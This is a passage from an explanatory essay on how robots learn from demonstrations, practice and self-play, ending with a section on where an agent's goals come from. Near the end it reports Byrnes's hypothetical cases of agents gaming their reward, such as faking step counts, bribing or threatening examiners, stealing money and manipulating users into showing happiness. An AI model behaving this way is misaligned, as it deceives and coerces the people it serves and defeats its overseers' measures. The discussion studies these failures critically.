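A is the advantage and R is the reward the robot collects between the two moments. Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. Then A = −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, which means the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead fumbles the cup during those ten steps and the network then predicts 105 more, A = −10 − 105 + 100 = −15.

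RECAP marks each action as positive if its advantage is above a threshold for the task, and as negative otherwise. The model learns to imitate both positive and negative actions, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot goes back to work, Amin and colleagues set the mark to positive, so the model produces the kind of action that usually went better than expected. The model can therefore learn from failures without repeating them.

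Human corrections always count as positive, whatever the network predicts, on the assumption that the expert is right. But Amin and colleagues point out that taking over disrupts the robot's behaviour, that even experts vary in quality, and that corrections can't improve subtle things such as overall speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to get the robot past places where it would otherwise stay stuck.

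RECAP more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with the model before practice, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. On box assembly, successes per hour fell after the first round of practice but were double the starting rate after the second. Each round included 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them.

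In the clearest test of practice, Amin and colleagues used no human corrections on a laundry task with T-shirts and shorts. After two rounds, each with 300 attempts on four robots, successes per hour had risen by 50%. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with its collar facing up, which the earlier policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again with no new demonstrations or corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. A robot can therefore unlearn a particular mistake by practising, as long as someone tells it which attempts failed.

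These results show that practice adds something to demonstrations, but not that it adds more than further teaching would, because no comparison model got the same number of extra hours with a tutor. People still labelled the outcomes and reset the scene.

Newer systems keep much of this recipe. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoids in shops and also treats every human correction as good. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tries to use human corrections more efficiently than HIL-SERL, but still starts each of its five tasks with 20 demonstrations and has a person ready with a 3D mouse. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises such methods for making the robot learn the entire task by reinforcement learning, when it could handle different parts separately. Luo and colleagues had already separated the parts to some extent when they joined four learned skills with scripted movements to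 assemble a whole motherboard.

### The same number of runs from people and from robots

A fair comparison between teaching and practice would train two copies of a robot on equal amounts of data, one copy on data from teaching and the other on data from practice. In *RLDG*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) came close to this by fine-tuning two general-purpose robot models either on successful runs by human operators or on the same number of successful runs by policies trained with reinforcement learning.

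On precise jobs such as plugging in connectors, the models that learned from the reinforcement-learning policies had success rates about 30% higher on average than those that learned from people. Xu and colleagues estimate that matching them would take six to ten times as many human demonstrations. On one insertion task, the models that learned from people levelled off at 90% even with far more data, while those that learned from the policies reached 100%. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to better actions and better coverage of the situations a robot may encounter.

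However, the policies that supplied the "robot" data were trained with HIL-SERL, which uses human demonstrations and takeovers. The experiment therefore compares raw human teaching with human teaching that a robot has improved through practice. Xu and colleagues also chose tasks that reinforcement learning can master. For a longer assembly task, they used human demonstrations to teach grasping and carrying, and reinforcement-learning data only for the final insertion.

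Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, collected new data without a human operator. Their system, VERITAS, starts with a policy that can already do many tasks. At the start of an attempt, a vision-language model draws a path for the gripper on the camera image, based on the scene and the instruction. The policy then proposes five short movements at a time, and the robot carries out the one that stays closest to the path. The system saves the successful attempts and fine-tunes the policy on them.

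Zhang and Shah trained some policies on runs the robot collected through this process and others on runs by expert operators, using 20, 30, 50 or 100 runs for each policy. They tested each policy 20 times on a real arm, over four tasks. With 50 runs, the policy trained on self-collected data put a carrot on a plate in 70% of tests, compared with 65% for the policy trained on human data. With 100 runs, their success rates were equal. When the task was to insert a marker, the success rates differed by no more than five percentage points, whatever the number of training runs.

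In 20 trials, a difference of five percentage points is a single success. Two policies with the same true success rate of 65% would differ by at least three successes by chance in about 40% of such comparisons. The two sources seem similarly useful for these tasks, but each comparison has too few trials to rule out a fairly large advantage for either one.

Collecting the human data might also have taken less robot time. Zhang and Shah counted only the runs they kept, after the system had discarded the failures. If the system succeeded half the time, 50 good runs would take about 100 attempts. An expert may need fewer attempts but has to be present for all of them.

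Human influence also shapes the self-collected data. The original policy learned from human demonstrations, and the model that drew the paths learned from pictures and text that people made. When Zhang and Shah tried an earlier method that used simple movements instead of a trained policy's proposals, it never succeeded. Their system can choose only among movements that the policy proposes, so it is unlikely to discover a technique very different from anything its teachers did.

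Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, instead measured how much robot time training required. In one of their tabletop setups, spending 10% more robot time on practice raised success from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. Their experiments covered both simulated and physical robots, so this is weaker evidence about hardware than a test on real arms alone. One person could supervise several robots at once, which also reduced the human time needed for practice.

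The reward in that study also came from human demonstrations. A model learned from them to predict how many steps remained, and the robot was rewarded for actions that reduced that number. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that this keeps the robot near situations the demonstrator handled well, where it can still improve on the demonstrator's approach. In a simple simulation, they demonstrated a route that wandered through five points before reaching its goal. The policy that copied it also wandered, but practice soon made its route almost direct.

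### When better teaching or a planner helps

Some of the limits blamed on human teaching come from the controls, because it is hard to steer a robot arm precisely with a handheld device. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) gave operators an automatic assistant that helped with alignment and the timing of contact while they fitted gears together. A policy trained on the assisted runs picked up the gear in 19 of 20 trials and fitted it in 9, while a policy trained on the same number of successful unassisted runs picked it up in 6 and never fitted it. Better tools may therefore raise the limit on what a robot can learn from demonstrations.

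A computer can also plan the demonstrations. *DATAFARM* (2026) used a planner, which works out a sequence of movements from the positions of the objects, and compared its demonstrations with human ones. Training on the planner's raw output gave a success rate of only 8.3%. After the researchers adapted the planner's demonstrations to suit the pretrained policy, the average rose to 56.7%, close to the 61.7% from human demonstrations. The average hides a difference between types of task:

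| Task type | Planner's demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric constraints | 65% | 50% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 35% | 45% |
| Understanding what the instruction refers to | 70% | 90% |

The planner did better when the task depended on geometry, and people did better when it depended on meaning. There was only one task of each type, so this may not hold generally, but it is plausible. A planner can calculate whether a mug will fit on a shelf more accurately than an operator can judge it by eye, but it needs another source of information to identify which mug a guest means by "mine".

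### What human data adds when robot data is thin

People can also teach a robot without operating it. XPENG's team trained a policy on about 5,000 hours of video, including unlabelled first-person video, recordings of people with hand and wrist positions marked, and runs in which operators steered robots. They compared it with a policy trained only on the robot runs.

With the extra human data, the robot's success rate at putting a banana in a basket from five different positions rose from 50% to 80%. Its success rate at putting a block in a box, among objects it had never seen in robot training, rose from 30% to 50%. With 20 trials per policy, either difference could be due to chance, though both favour the extra data. That data combined recorded human movements with unlabelled video, and these trials can't separate their effects.

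The same policy stacked bowls in 15 of 20 trials. Bowl stacking appeared in the human recordings but not in the robot data, so the robot probably learned the task from the recordings. However, the team didn't test the robot-only policy on this task, so it's unclear how often the robot would have succeeded without the human recordings.

*XPACE* also measured how far each policy's predicted movements were from recorded ones, without running the robot. Keeping human recordings in the training mix to the end reduced this error by 10.0% for tasks that were common in both the robot and human data, and by 22.7% for tasks that appeared only in the human data. Tasks covered by neither source showed no comparable benefit. Human data therefore seems to help most where robot data is missing, but only if people have recorded something relevant.

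*UMI-Bridge* (2026) reports a stronger result on physical robots, though for only two tasks, wiping stains and sorting produce. It supplements ordinary robot demonstrations with recordings that people make using a handheld gripper. Adding these recordings to the full set of robot demonstrations raised average success from 62.5% to 95%. Adding them to only a quarter of the robot demonstrations gave 77.5%, which is higher than the full set achieved alone.

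These studies compare two kinds of human teaching, because people also steered the robots in the "robot-only" data. They show that a company can save robot time by recording people directly, but not whether letting the robot practise alone would save as much.

### Which tasks favour which source

Practice has the clearest advantage on short, precise tasks that are easy to repeat and check. Inserting a memory card is one example, since the card is either in the slot or not, and the arm can pull it out and try again. A person can show the robot roughly what to do, but can't easily demonstrate the exact forces or the fastest movement. Practice also helps on longer jobs such as making espresso, if someone labels the attempts and the robot already succeeds fairly often.

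Human data is more useful when a task comes in many variations or depends on what an instruction means. A household robot has to deal with different mugs, counters and requests, and would need a very long time to encounter them all through practice. Recordings of people can cover much of that variety more quickly. For walking, a simulator is usually the better choice, because it can both vary the conditions and score each attempt.

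None of these experiments shows that starting with human demonstrations permanently limits a physical robot. To test that, researchers would need an arm that had learned the same task well without demonstrations, and Luo and colleagues tried to train one but failed. Copying people does limit a robot if it learns no other way, but reinforcement learning can take it past that limit, as it did for the Go program AlphaGo Master.

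A robot learning to hand over a mug can practise gripping and carrying by itself, using sensors to detect spills, but it needs practice with people to learn how guests reach and when they are ready to take the mug. A success rate measures only part of what makes a handover good. In XPENG's test, the robot got full marks for handing over the cola, even if the person found the handover awkward.

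## Whether an agent trained without people can work with them later

A robot that has practised thousands of handovers with a simulated partner may still drop the mug the first time a guest reaches for it. The robot and its partner have got used to each other's habits, such as when to reach and when to let go, and the guest doesn't share them. Such a habit is a convention if another would have worked just as well, like driving on the left or the right. Agents that train together settle on conventions, but these may not be the ones that people use.

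### A passing game

Suppose a robot meets a person in a narrow corridor, and each can keep to their own left or right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and the team scores 1. Otherwise they block each other and the team scores 0.

| | Person keeps left | Person keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Robot keeps right | 0 | 1 |

In self-play, a copy of the robot takes the person's place. If the robot and its copy both start out keeping left 55% of the time, keeping left scores 0.55 on average and keeping right scores 0.45, so training makes both keep left more often. This raises the average score for keeping left further, until both always keep left and score 1 every time. If they had started at 45%, they would have ended up always keeping right, also with a perfect score.

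If 90% of people keep right, a robot that learned to keep right will get past 90% of them, and one that learned to keep left will get past only 10%. The two outcomes are equally likely before training, so the designers should expect a success rate of about 50% with people, even though the robot will score 100% in training. More self-play can't help a robot that already has a perfect score. The robot could get past nearly everyone by watching which side the person chooses and choosing the same one, but it gains nothing by learning this when its training partner always keeps left.

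The Go program AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem, because Go is a competition. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In games that involve cooperation, self-play alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will play well with people, even with infinite computing power.

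Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate the difference between competition and cooperation with two small games in which an agent assumes that the other player will make the best move. In the competitive game, the agent picks a move that guarantees it 3 points, the opponent makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, it picks a move that would earn 8 points if its partner also chose well, but the partner chooses differently and they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

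Real tasks allow many more conventions than a corridor does. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that trained together on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The agents came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a convention no human partner would immediately understand. Physical tasks leave room for even more private conventions. *Moving Out* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that two players in a grid-based game can pass an object in only a few places, but in the physical world they can hold and turn it in many ways.

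### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. The team earns 20 points for each soup delivered. In one of the five kitchens, Coordination Ring, the cooks walk in a loop around a counter and block each other unless they go in the same direction.

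The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in a small population whose members practised with each other. For a third type, they first recorded people playing together, about 16 games per kitchen, and used behaviour cloning to train a network to imitate them. They then trained this agent by reinforcement learning to earn points with the network as its partner.

They first tested every agent with a stand-in for a person, a second imitation network trained on games that the first network had not seen. The self-play agents had done very well with copies of themselves, but with this network they struggled to match even an agent that simply copied people. The agents that had practised with the human model did much better.

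Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall lead was statistically significant after the researchers removed 41 games, including ones in which people got in the agent's way on purpose. With those games included, its lead over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

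In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually relied on people walking in one particular direction and kept colliding with them until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots, and sometimes waited there while the person filled the other one. The gap between the agents was smaller with people than in simulation, probably because people worked out the agents' habits and adjusted. A household robot might benefit in the same way, but its owner would have to do the adapting.

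The experiment doesn't show why the human model helped. An imitation network is more erratic than a fully trained agent, so practising with one might help by exposing the agent to more situations, even if the network doesn't resemble a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

### Practising with many different partners

Two years later, a DeepMind team tried to get the same benefit without human data. In Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, the method has three steps:

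1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each starting from different random weights, so that they can arrive at different conventions.
2. Save three versions of each agent: untrained, half-trained and fully trained.
3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent with partners drawn from them.

The frozen partners never adapt, so the new agent has to adapt to them. In the corridor, some partners would keep left, some would keep right and some would hesitate, so the new agent would do best to watch before moving.

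The untrained and half-trained partners were essential. The table shows the average number of soups per game with and without them.

| Test partner | Trained with all versions | Trained with fully trained versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Adding partners helped, but the gains were small beyond 32 original agents. With the network that imitates people, the average rose from 8.4 soups with four original agents to 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

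Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each. People delivered more soup with the new agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a human model. They also preferred it as a partner, though this doesn't show whether they would feel able to rely on it. One player complained that some agents "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

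This is the best evidence that an agent can train without people and still work well with them. But the rival agent trained with a human model built from very little data. The team recorded five games per kitchen and used only half of that data for the model. They also chose between designs by testing them with simulated partners, one of which imitated people, so human data had some influence on the choice even though the agent never trained on it.

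Random variation between training runs also produces different ways of earning the same reward, but not different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so all the self-play partners make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions might reasonably start a tomato soup anyway, and an agent trained only with partners that make onion soup would then spoil it. To avoid this, designers have to include partners trained to pursue something other than the best score, which requires some idea of what people want.

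Later methods aim for variety more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains agents to find conventions that differ from one another. In a study with 25 people in Coordination Ring, its agent was the only one of four to beat the average score people reached with an expert human partner, though only narrowly (p = 0.045). Ordinary self-play found a convention that suited about half of the situations where the choice mattered.

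Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained to cook in any kitchen might have to learn more general conventions, closer to those people use. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, using a foraging game where both players have to go to the same one of two goals. An agent trained by self-play on many layouts coped well with new layouts, but when the partner was also new, it scored about half as much as an agent that had also practised with varied partners. In tests with 73 people in two *Overcooked* kitchens, the agent that had practised with varied layouts and partners scored highest of the six types, although it had never trained in those kitchens.

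### A penalty for straying from human play

The board game Diplomacy mixes competition with cooperation. Seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War, and they often need another player's support for an attack to succeed. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from moves.

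Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA to play the board game Diplomacy by self-play alone. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that DORA was superhuman in a two-player version, where cooperation has no role. In the full game, a single DORA among six agents trained on human data did no better than average. A single agent trained on human data lost badly among six DORAs. Each type of agent did well among players that shared its conventions, and DORA's conventions were very different from human ones.

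In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues changed what the agent tried to maximise. Their method also affects how the agent plans its moves, but the basic objective is

u(π) − λ KL(π‖τ)

Here u(π) is the average score that policy π earns. The policy τ imitates people, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖τ) measures how far π departs from τ. For a single situation, it is the sum over all actions a of π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a)), where π(a) and τ(a) are the probabilities that the two policies give to a. λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play. When λ is 0, the agent maximizes only its score, and when λ is very large, it copies people.

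In the corridor, 90% of people keep right, so τ gives 0.9 to right and 0.1 to left. Suppose λ is 0.1:

| Robot's convention | Score in self-play, u(π) | KL(π‖τ) | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 2.30 | 0.77 |
| Always right | 1 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

Both conventions still work equally well in self-play, but the penalty now makes the robot prefer the human one. A real advantage can still outweigh this preference. If keeping left earned 1.5 because of a wider doorway on that side, its total after the penalty would be 1.27, and the robot would keep left. Raising λ to 0.3 would cut this total to 0.81, compared with 0.97 for keeping right, so the robot would keep right again.

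The penalty can discourage good moves for the same reason. If people almost never make a move, τ gives it a probability near zero, and the penalty for relying on it becomes very large. Under a strong penalty of this kind, AlphaGo Zero might not have learned to prefer its new corner sequences. Losing such moves matters less in a game where an unfamiliar move can confuse an ally.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* reports a 200-game tournament in which two versions of the new agent played with people, including experts. Both versions had a higher average score than any person who played more than two games. Players competed for individual points, so the result shows that the agents could play well among people, but not that people found them good allies.

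### Half an hour of human driving

Driving needs conventions as well as skill. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. In principle, a driver could earn this reward while reversing or driving on the wrong side of the road. The researchers added a penalty for departing from a policy that imitated people, and varied how much human driving that policy had learned from.

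Their formula reverses the order of the two policies, to KL(τ‖π). It penalises a driver for assigning too little probability to what people do, whereas the Diplomacy version penalises an agent for doing what people rarely do. Both pull the learned policy toward human behaviour.

After each driver had about 60 years of simulated practice, the researchers put it among cars that replayed the recorded movements of human drivers.

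| Human driving data | Trips with a collision the driver caused | Trips where it left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human data cut these collisions by two-thirds, and 30 hours brought no clear further reduction. A leading imitation method trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions on 1.6% of trips. However, the drivers trained with human data left the road about twice as often as those trained without it.

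The drivers trained with human data also kept a greater distance from other cars and gave way at intersections. They took 64 time steps on average to finish a trip, compared with 38 for the drivers trained without it, so part of the gain may come from driving more slowly. The recorded cars couldn't react, and some drove into the test car. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would carry over to real roads.

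### A robot that expects the parcel too soon

In an experiment very close to the mug problem, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026, *When Will You Hand It Over?*) trained a simulated humanoid to receive a half-kilogram parcel from a simulated hand. The receiver and the giver learned together by self-play. A handover counted as a success only if the robot ended up holding the parcel by itself, without dropping it, letting it slip more than 3 centimetres or pressing hard on the giver's hand.

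The researchers ran the experiment twice, from different random starting points. The receiver succeeded in 95% of handovers with its own partner in the first run and 89.5% in the second. With unfamiliar givers that followed a script, it succeeded in only 30.5% in both runs.

To find the cause, the researchers changed one thing about the giver at a time. Removing its small position corrections made almost no difference. Making it start one second late cut the receiver's success from 95% to 6% in one run and from 87% to 33.5% in the other. (The 87% comes from a repeat of the 89.5% test.) In training, the giver and receiver had shared a reward that any delay reduced, so the giver had always started at once. The receiver had learned to reach out immediately and take the parcel in mid-movement, so the robot's hand was already closing when the parcel came late.

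The fix was to hold the giver's hand still for a random time of up to one second before each handover, without telling the receiver. The results after 300 more training updates are below, with a slash separating the two runs.

| Giver | Self-play only | More self-play, no delays | More self-play, random delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own partner, starting at once | 95% / 87% | 97.5% / 91.5% | 95.5% / 93% |
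| Own partner, one second late | 6% / 33.5% | 28% / 33.5% | 93.5% / 89% |
| Unfamiliar scripted givers | 30.5% / 30.5% | 35% / 41% | 80.5% / 80% |

The middle column shows that extra practice alone did little. The receiver also improved with givers that started later than any it had practised with, from 23.5% to 77% in one run and from 11% to 55.5% in the other.

During the original training, the receiver had practised about half the time with its current partner and otherwise with one of up to eight saved versions of that partner. Saved versions had made a great difference in *Overcooked*, but here they all started immediately, so they didn't vary in the one way that mattered. A designer can't assume that a large collection of partners will differ in the ways people do. Khoshnazar and colleagues knew what to vary because they had diagnosed the failure and knew that people start when they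 are ready. The robot benefited from its designers' knowledge of people, although it needed no recordings of them.

Every version of the receiver still succeeded less than 5% of the time with one type of giver, which pulled away for good if the parcel moved more than 3 centimetres before release. Someone handing over a hot drink might be just as cautious. The experiment also took place entirely in simulation, without people, and used exact positions instead of camera images. The researchers who ran it also wrote the scripts for the unfamiliar givers.

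### Real robots with real partners

A few physical robots trained with simulated partners have gone on to work with human ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Contracts for Plug-Compatible Human-Humanoid Collaboration*, trained a humanoid to carry loads with a partner that was learning at the same time. In simulation, policies trained this way succeeded 77% to 82% of the time on average, compared with 56.5% for a policy whose training partner followed a script.

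In tests on the real robot, a person took the partner's place, and the robot had no further training. It succeeded in all five trials in a tight space and in four out of five with a very long object. The policy trained with a scripted partner succeeded in two out of five on each task. Five trials per task give only a rough idea of the success rates, but they show that a robot can learn to carry things with people without practising with them.

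Carrying may be an easy case, because both partners hold the same rigid object and can feel or see where it is going. The robot also had help that a household robot might not get. A motion-capture system tracked the person, and a vision-language model trained on human-made data suggested the route. *Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025) describes a different humanoid that relied only on its sense of its own body. The paper reports that 23 participants confirmed the robot yielded to their movements as they carried things together.

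*i-Sim2Real* (2022) took the opposite approach with a table tennis robot. The researchers recorded people playing, built a rough model of their behaviour, and trained the robot against that model in simulation. The robot then played with real people, and the researchers used the data to improve the model for another round of training. The robot learned to rally consistently with non-professionals. With this method, designers don't have to guess how people vary, but they need people to play with the robot before it plays well.

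### Making up for missed contact

The handover experiment gives some reason to think that later contact can be enough for a robot that has already trained alone. Khoshnazar and colleagues also trained receivers with random delays from the beginning, and these succeeded with unfamiliar givers 81% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. The receivers that encountered delays only after self-play reached 80% in both runs. They had more training in total, so this doesn't show that it's better to wait, but there was no sign that the late start had done lasting harm.

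Some initial training without people can even help an agent learn to work with them. Carroll and colleagues found that in most *Overcooked* kitchens, agents that trained with a competent human model from the start never learned to play well, because they relied on the model to earn the points. The researchers therefore started each agent with a copy of itself as its partner, then gradually replaced the copy with the human model. A robot could similarly fail to learn a task if its tutor always finished it.

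A larger example is R1-Zero, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025. It learned to reason about mathematics and code by reinforcement learning, without human examples of reasoning. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was right, so the model's reasoning could take any form that worked. R1-Zero became much better at solving problems, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. As in the corridor, nothing in training favoured the convention people would have preferred.

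DeepSeek trained its next model, R1, on a few thousand readable examples before using reinforcement learning again, this time with an added reward for keeping to one language. The reasoning became easier to follow, although DeepSeek found that the language reward slightly reduced performance. A fairly small amount of human guidance was enough, as in the driving experiment.

R1-Zero began as a model trained on an enormous amount of human text, so it had not developed without people, and it already knew the languages it mixed. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the same original model instead of repairing R1-Zero, and trained it differently, with examples that included some of R1-Zero's reasoning edited by people. R1 is therefore stronger evidence that a little human data can prevent an unreadable style than that it can correct one later.

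Some evidence suggests that late correction may not fully work. Achille, Rovere and Soatto, in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), trained networks to recognise blurred pictures and later switched to sharp ones, to imitate a child who has cataracts removed. If the blur lasted too long, the networks never fully caught up, even with further training. Starting with upside-down pictures did no lasting harm. Blur removes fine detail, which a network usually learns to detect early, while an upside-down picture keeps the same edges and textures.

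A robot that has never encountered people will still have learned about edges, movement, weight and contact. Its ignorance of people may therefore be more like the effect of training on upside-down pictures than on blurred ones, and easier to correct. This is only a guess, because the networks in that experiment were classifying pictures and had no partner to work with. The result would also depend on the simulator, since a robot that had seen only smooth plastic shapes might have trouble recognising a hand in a sleeve.

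Long training can cause a different problem, whatever the robot has been learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues gave networks one new task after another. Standard networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks, until they did no better than a shallow network. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills. A robot that had practised alone for years might therefore be slow to learn about people simply because it had already learned so much else.

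Sutton, who wants agents to learn throughout their lives, was one of Dohare's co-authors. The team also found that they could preserve the network's ability to learn by continually resetting a small share of its least-used units to random values. A company that plans to introduce people late could use a similar method from the start.

### The comparison with deprived children

One possible comparison for an isolated robot is a child who grew up without enough care. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project provides unusually strong evidence about such children because the researchers assigned care at random. They worked with young children in Romanian institutions, where each staff member looked after many children. They placed about half with foster families, while the others continued to receive the usual care. They also followed children who had never lived in an institution.

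The foster children did better than those who stayed in institutions, including on intelligence tests and in forming secure attachments to their carers. But their average intelligence score remained well below that of children who had never lived in an institution. On several measures, children who moved to a family before about age two did better than those who moved later.

Both this project and the blurred-picture experiment suggest that late experience can help a great deal without making up for everything, and that timing can matter. They also suggest a way to study the question in robots: engineers can train identical copies, introduce people at a different stage for each, and compare them after the same amount of training.

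Most of the rest of the analogy fails. The children lacked affection, attention and stimulation at an age when they depended on adults for everything, whereas an isolated robot lacks one kind of data and may have been trained very well on everything else. A child's brain also develops on a biological timetable, while a network's ability to learn depends largely on settings that engineers can change.

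The children's losses were also far harder to reverse. A company can save a copy of a robot's network before a long period of isolation and restore it if the training goes wrong, but a child cannot repeat infancy. If a kitchen robot fumbles its first handover because a guest hesitates, its makers can retrain it in simulation with a partner that hesitates.

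## Where the agent's goals and restraint come from

A robot that develops without teachers still gets its goal from people, because someone has to write its reward. If the designers of the isolated kitchen robot leave something out of that reward, no guest will be there during training to complain about it. A robot with a tutor has a different problem, because its reward depends on what the tutor happens to notice.

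### How a sensible reward can go wrong

Suppose the kitchen robot's task is to fill a mug and pass it to a guest. Its designers want quick service, so they give a reward of 1 when the mug leaves the gripper, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The robot then earns the most by dropping the mug almost at once. The designers could require the mug to end up in a hand, and later subtract half a point for a spill. The table shows what each version of the reward is worth to the robot.

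| What the robot does | Mug leaves gripper | Mug is in a hand | Mug is in a hand, with spill penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a full mug at step 5 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.48 |
| Shoves a full mug into a hand at step 30 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Shoves a nearly empty mug into a hand at step 30 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Waits for a firm hold on a full mug at step 60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The patient handover never scores highest. The spill penalty makes it score better than shoving a full mug, but a robot that pours only a mouthful can shove the mug without spilling. The designers could add terms for how full the mug is and how much force the robot uses, but each term addresses only the bad behaviour they have thought of.

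In reward misspecification, the reward itself favours behaviour that the designers don't want. In a well-known case, an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game scored highly by circling and repeatedly hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

A robot can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the reward counts only gentle, full handovers, but the simulated hand always appears at the right-hand end of the counter. The robot might learn to take mugs to that end, and do so in a real kitchen even when the guest is sitting on the left.

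The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) explains in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a planning agent usually compares plans using a learned estimate of future reward, because the real reward arrives only after it acts. Training keeps the estimate close to the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though the drug would be very rewarding.

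The two faults need different remedies. If the reward is misspecified, more practice makes the robot better at the wrong thing. Practice often corrects a misgeneralised goal, however. For example, a robot that takes a mug to the empty end of the counter gets no reward and updates its estimate. Byrnes points out that this can fail even if the agent keeps learning. Its first mistake may be irreversible, such as pouring boiling water on someone, or it may avoid the situations that would correct its goal.

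### Silver and Sutton's two loops

Silver and Sutton accept that a single measurement is not enough for an agent that has to do whatever its user asks. They propose combining many measurements and letting the user's reactions influence the combination. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and output the reward. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wanted to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wanted to learn Spanish.

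The agent then learns in two loops. In the inner loop, it practises to get as much of the current reward as it can. In the outer loop, the system adjusts the reward to improve the user's feedback. Silver and Sutton don't give a formula, but a simple version for the kitchen robot could be

r = −t − 0.1m − wF

Here r is the reward for one handover, t is its duration in seconds, m is the volume of coffee spilled in millilitres, and F is the force on the guest's hand in newtons. The outer loop adjusts w, the weight on force. Suppose a shove takes 2 seconds, spills 10 millilitres and presses with 20 newtons, while a patient handover takes 5 seconds, spills nothing and presses with 2 newtons.

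| Weight on force, w | Reward for a shove | Reward for a patient handover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −5 |
| 0.2 | −7 | −5.4 |

The robot shoves at first. If guests complain and the outer loop raises w above about 0.11, the patient handover becomes the better choice, and the robot can practise it thousands of times without further comment. But the outer loop can only use what the robot measures. If the robot had no force sensor, the complaints might lead the system to adjust the weight on time or spills instead.

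The measurements can include people's own reports, such as whether someone enjoyed a cake after eating it. Silver and Sutton also expect an agent to recognise when it is causing distress and change its behaviour. In a familiar thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton think signs of human concern could change the reward long before that happened.

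They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise those goals when someone exploits them. They acknowledge "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. Silver said on a DeepMind podcast that he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained to be done.

Under the proposal, an agent could learn its skills without demonstrations and still get its goals through human contact. The fully isolated kitchen robot couldn't get its goals this way, because it has no user whose reactions could adjust the reward.

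### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes agrees that powerful future AI will probably be based on reinforcement learning agents like those Silver and Sutton describe, but disagrees that their two loops would make such agents safe.

He first looks for ways an agent could game each measurement. An agent rewarded according to a step counter could attach the counter to a paint shaker or force its user to exercise. An agent rewarded according to Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. It might also steal money in case extra resources helped with the Spanish lessons.

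User feedback has the same problem because it is also a measurement. If the reward depends on signs of happiness and distress, an agent can raise it by manipulating or coercing people into showing more happiness and less distress. A kitchen robot might do something much milder, such as serving only the guests who never complain.

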